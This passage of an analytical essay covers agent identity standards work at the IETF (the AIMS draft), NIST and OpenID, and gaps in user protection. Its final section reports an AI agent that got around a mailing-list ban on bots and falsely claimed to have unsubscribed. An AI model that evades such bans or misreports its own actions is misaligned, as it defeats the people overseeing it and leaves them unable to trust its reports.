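The authors know those parts well because they wrote many of them. The July draft by Kasselman and colleagues lists 22 other IETF documents that readers need to follow it, not counting two that only define words such as MUST. Fourteen of the 22 share at least one author with AIMS. That experience is a good reason to trust the draft's account of how the standards fit together. But it also means that a handful of people have shaped both the standards and the guidance for combining them, and they are less likely than outsiders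 to conclude that a standard is unsuitable.

#### Support and objections

At the June meeting, most speakers wanted WIMSE to take on the work. Paul Carleton of Anthropic said that companies using MCP kept asking how agents should authenticate. Yaron Sheffer was also in favour, but thought the text read like a "shopping list of standards" and wanted it to explain where WIMSE's methods stop and OAuth's begin. Rosomakho supported adoption while acknowledging that a co-author might be biased. The IETF minutes also record a worry that the group had older documents to finish first.

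The main objection in Vienna was to the draft's premise that agents are workloads. One participant opposed adoption "at this stage" because the draft mixed up definitions, and another asked whether the group could separate the two ideas. A third doubted that every agent is a workload and asked whether software with only a client identifier and a secret would count. The question matters for the assistant on Ana's laptop, which may have no provisioning service to check it and no credential except her login. The IETF minutes list more supporters, including Steele, than opponents.

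Kasselman is also one of WIMSE's two chairs. Farrel and Crocker write that chairs choose a document's editors and judge whether the group has reached consensus, but their own views on a draft carry no special weight. The other chair, Justin Richer, opened the June discussion and promised the call for adoption in July. Kasselman also spoke as chair in June and said a call might help focus attention. IETF chairs commonly write drafts, but it would be safest for the other chair to judge the consensus on them.

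A call for adoption is an email to the group's mailing list. In a 2024 call in the IETF's archive, about a different WIMSE draft, people could reply that they were in favour, were against, needed more information, or were not interested. Opponents were asked to give reasons if possible. Anyone on the list could reply, even if they had not attended a meeting.

#### What adoption changed

Adoption gave WIMSE control of the text, so the group can now rewrite any part of AIMS, appoint different editors or drop the document. Farrel and Crocker say that adopting a document does not mean approving it.

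Even publication as an RFC might not make AIMS a standard. The intended status of the July version was "informational", which the IETF uses for documents that aren't standards. In June, Kasselman suggested that AIMS could fit the group's charter as a guide to best practice, which would carry more weight. A company that advertises its product as "built on the IETF's agent identity standard" is therefore claiming a status that AIMS doesn't yet have.

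### Governments as conveners

Governments have mostly supported this work instead of directing it. In February 2026, NIST published its concept paper on agent identity and invited anyone to comment by email until 2 April. NIST proposed a project at its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence to build example systems from commercial products in the center's laboratories and publish a practical guide. It also wanted to share what it learned with the standards bodies.

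The candidates for the project included MCP, OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE, which all came from outside the government, and NIST's own digital identity guidelines. In its paper, NIST asked commenters how to link an agent's identity to a human's so that the human could approve the agent's actions, but it didn't propose requiring that approval.

The guide will be voluntary. NIST calls the measures in such documents recommendations and makes each organisation responsible for assessing its own risks before adopting them. The concept paper cites no law or procurement rule that requires anyone to use the standards it lists. A government could still require its suppliers to follow those standards by contract, without waiting for NIST or the IETF.

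The project's first phase would also cover only part of Ana's trip. NIST planned to focus on companies and other organisations, where it is easier to monitor agents and control what they can access. One suggested use was an agent that manages employees' calendars, which would suit Ana's work calendar. But NIST excluded "external agents from untrusted sources" from the initial effort, and the hotel agent comes from a company that Ana's employer has never dealt with. NIST also left agents for individuals and the public to possible later phases. Starting with the easier case makes sense, but consumers will have to wait longer for guidance, and they have no security department to advise them in the meantime.

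### Decisions that AIMS leaves to companies

In AIMS, a policy is the set of rules and settings for the rest of the system, such as how long credentials last and what an agent may do. Kasselman and colleagues leave the content and format of policies out of scope, and write that these are "not recommended as a target for standardization" within the specification. They also leave out the criteria for judging whether a company complies.

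The March version already contained these exclusions and the rule that an authorization server MAY decide that a request needs the user's confirmation, and the July version keeps the same wording for both. At the June meeting, the presentation described policy and compliance as "very deployment specific", and nobody in the recorded discussion disagreed.

The exclusions have good engineering reasons. Hospitals and hotels face different risks and laws, and a rule that suited both would probably be too vague to help either. Many companies already have software that manages access policies, and Kasselman said in June that the draft should leave room for it. A general rule requiring a human to approve every payment could also add to consent fatigue.

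But suppose two travel companies follow AIMS in full. The first requires Ana's approval for any booking she can't cancel. The second lets its agent book whatever her token permits, because its managers found that customers give up when they are asked too many questions. Both companies give their agents unique identifiers and short-lived credentials, and both companies keep tamper-evident logs. An auditor who checks each company's logs against that company's policy could pass them both, although only the first company would have asked Ana about the room.

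Ana's protection then depends on someone at the company that deploys the agent. That person might be a security engineer who worries about fraud, or a product manager whose bonus depends on completed bookings. Smaller companies may keep the default settings of the product they bought, in which case the product's maker has decided for them. Several companies that employ AIMS authors make such products, so they may still set the policy that the draft leaves out.

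The draft makes it a MUST to keep credentials away from the language model, even though no IETF document can force a company to do so. The inability to force companies to treat their customers well is therefore not a sufficient reason to leave out a rule about it.

A standard could also leave the content of a policy open while requiring companies to disclose parts of it. For example, AIMS could require an agent's operator to tell users which kinds of action need their approval. The hospital and the hotel could still require approval for different kinds of action, but Ana could compare the two travel companies before choosing one. The July draft comes close to this by requiring a policy to be "versioned" and "reviewable". But it doesn't specify who should be able to review the policy, so a company could meet the "reviewable" condition by showing it only to its own staff.

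### Questions that pass between groups

No group is clearly responsible for some decisions because each expects another to deal with them. A session at the Vienna meeting considered whether the IETF should set up a new group, called agentproto, for communication between agents. The main presenters came from Nokia, China Mobile, Huawei, Cisco and Alibaba. One of their examples was a business trip much like Ana's, in which the user cancels the hotel but keeps the flight.

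The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) record several non-binding shows of hands. People favoured forming a group by 154 to 51 but rejected the proposed scope by 124 to 38. 137 people said they were willing to write or review drafts, but only 42 said they were willing to implement the protocols.

Naveed Ihsanullah asked who would remain responsible for an agent after its session ended and its credentials expired. The proposed charter left identity to WIMSE and OAuth, but Ihsanullah pointed out that those groups deal with credentials for running software, not with lasting ownership. Thomas Hardjono asked whether the work would cover ownership for the purpose of legal liability, and said the American Bar Association was interested. The minutes record no answer to either question. WIMSE's AIMS draft doesn't require an agent to have a named owner.

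Suresh Krishnan, one of the presenters, expected OAuth to handle the policy on what an agent may do and how to communicate it, but OAuth leaves most such decisions to whoever runs the authorization server. Altanai Bisht objected to excluding the security of agents' behaviour from the new group's scope, and wanted the protocol to at least provide signals to help applications detect misuse.

Dividing up the work is sensible, provided another group has agreed to take on what the first one leaves out. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, finds less direct duplication between the two organisations than people might expect, because groups with similar names often work on different problems. One IETF group, for instance, is developing a way for publishers to state how AI systems may use their content, but leaves enforcement and the authentication of crawlers to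 others. Another group has agreed to work on authenticating crawlers, but nobody at the Vienna session could point to a group that had agreed to work out who is accountable for an agent in the long term.

### The profession's own agenda

The OpenID Foundation's October 2025 whitepaper, by South and colleagues, is the closest thing identity specialists have to a shared plan. South and colleagues recommend established tools such as OAuth for agents that operate within one company's systems, and advise developers against inventing their own. They also identify harder problems that still need work, including how to handle agents that work across companies or delegate to other agents, and how people can keep up with approval requests as the number grows.

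The standards bodies have made uneven progress on this agenda since then. AIMS follows the advice to reuse what exists. Delegation across companies has advanced furthest, and the chaining draft is already approved for publication. Most of what has been published on human approval, the least advanced area, consists of individual drafts and the optional rule in AIMS.

This order is understandable, because engineers can test whether two servers exchange tokens correctly, and their customers will pay for that. It is much harder to test whether Ana understood a question on her phone, which depends on design and psychology as much as on protocols. But these bodies will probably keep solving the first kind of problem faster unless people with other expertise join them.

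### Who speaks for users

The minutes of the two WIMSE meetings, the agentproto session and the W3C call do not identify anyone as representing a consumer, labour, disability or civil-society group, but they give affiliations for only some speakers.

The Internet Society's short guide to the wimse group, *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* (2026), says that the group's work may affect "consumer (enterprises mostly) choice". That is accurate for workload identity, which companies buy to manage their own software. But the group is now also responsible for a document that covers when an agent has to ask a person for permission, and many of those people will not be acting for an enterprise.

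The WIMSE agenda in Vienna included five minutes for a proposal on human authorization, which would let services check evidence of a person's approval. The presenter was due to speak remotely but didn't appear. In the same session, the group spent ten minutes on how an agent could keep using someone's data when that person can't be contacted.

Kieran Sweeney complained that the proposed AUDIT group neglected consumers, which shows that one person can raise such a point without an organisation behind them. But Sweeney is building a product in this field and already had a reason to read the charter. Someone who only uses agents is unlikely to learn that a charter exists until after comments have closed.

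#### A mailing list for humans

In 2026, the W3C's Credentials Community Group had to decide whether AI agents could take part. An agent had been replying to many messages on the group's mailing list and causing problems. Joe Andrieu, a member of the group, emailed the agent to ask it to unsubscribe. It replied that it had unsubscribed, but it hadn't, and the chairs had to remove it with help from W3C staff.

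At the group's call on 7 April, Mahmoud Alkhraishi, one of the chairs, reminded everyone that only humans may post to the list and that they must write their own messages. Alkhraishi said that bots were already banned and that the agent had somehow got around the ban. According to the W3C minutes, the purpose is to make sure the group can attribute every message to an individual.

The rule is harder to apply to people who use AI to help them write. Alkhraishi said some participants who speak English as a second language find these tools useful, but worried that wordy messages would overwhelm other participants. In April the group had no firm policy on this, and the W3C was working on its own. A strict ban would make it harder for some people to take part in a process that already favours fluent English speakers with time to spare, but unlimited use could add to an already high volume of messages.

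The ban also has practical limits. The group's list still carries an automatic weekly summary of changes to its specifications, and the attendance record for the same call includes an AI notetaker. The IETF session on agentproto went further, with one of its chairs, Orie Steele, using an AI agent to compile the draft minutes from the human notetakers' notes, the chat and the slides. The minutes disclose this, include a request for participants to correct any mistakes, and make the chairs responsible for the final version.
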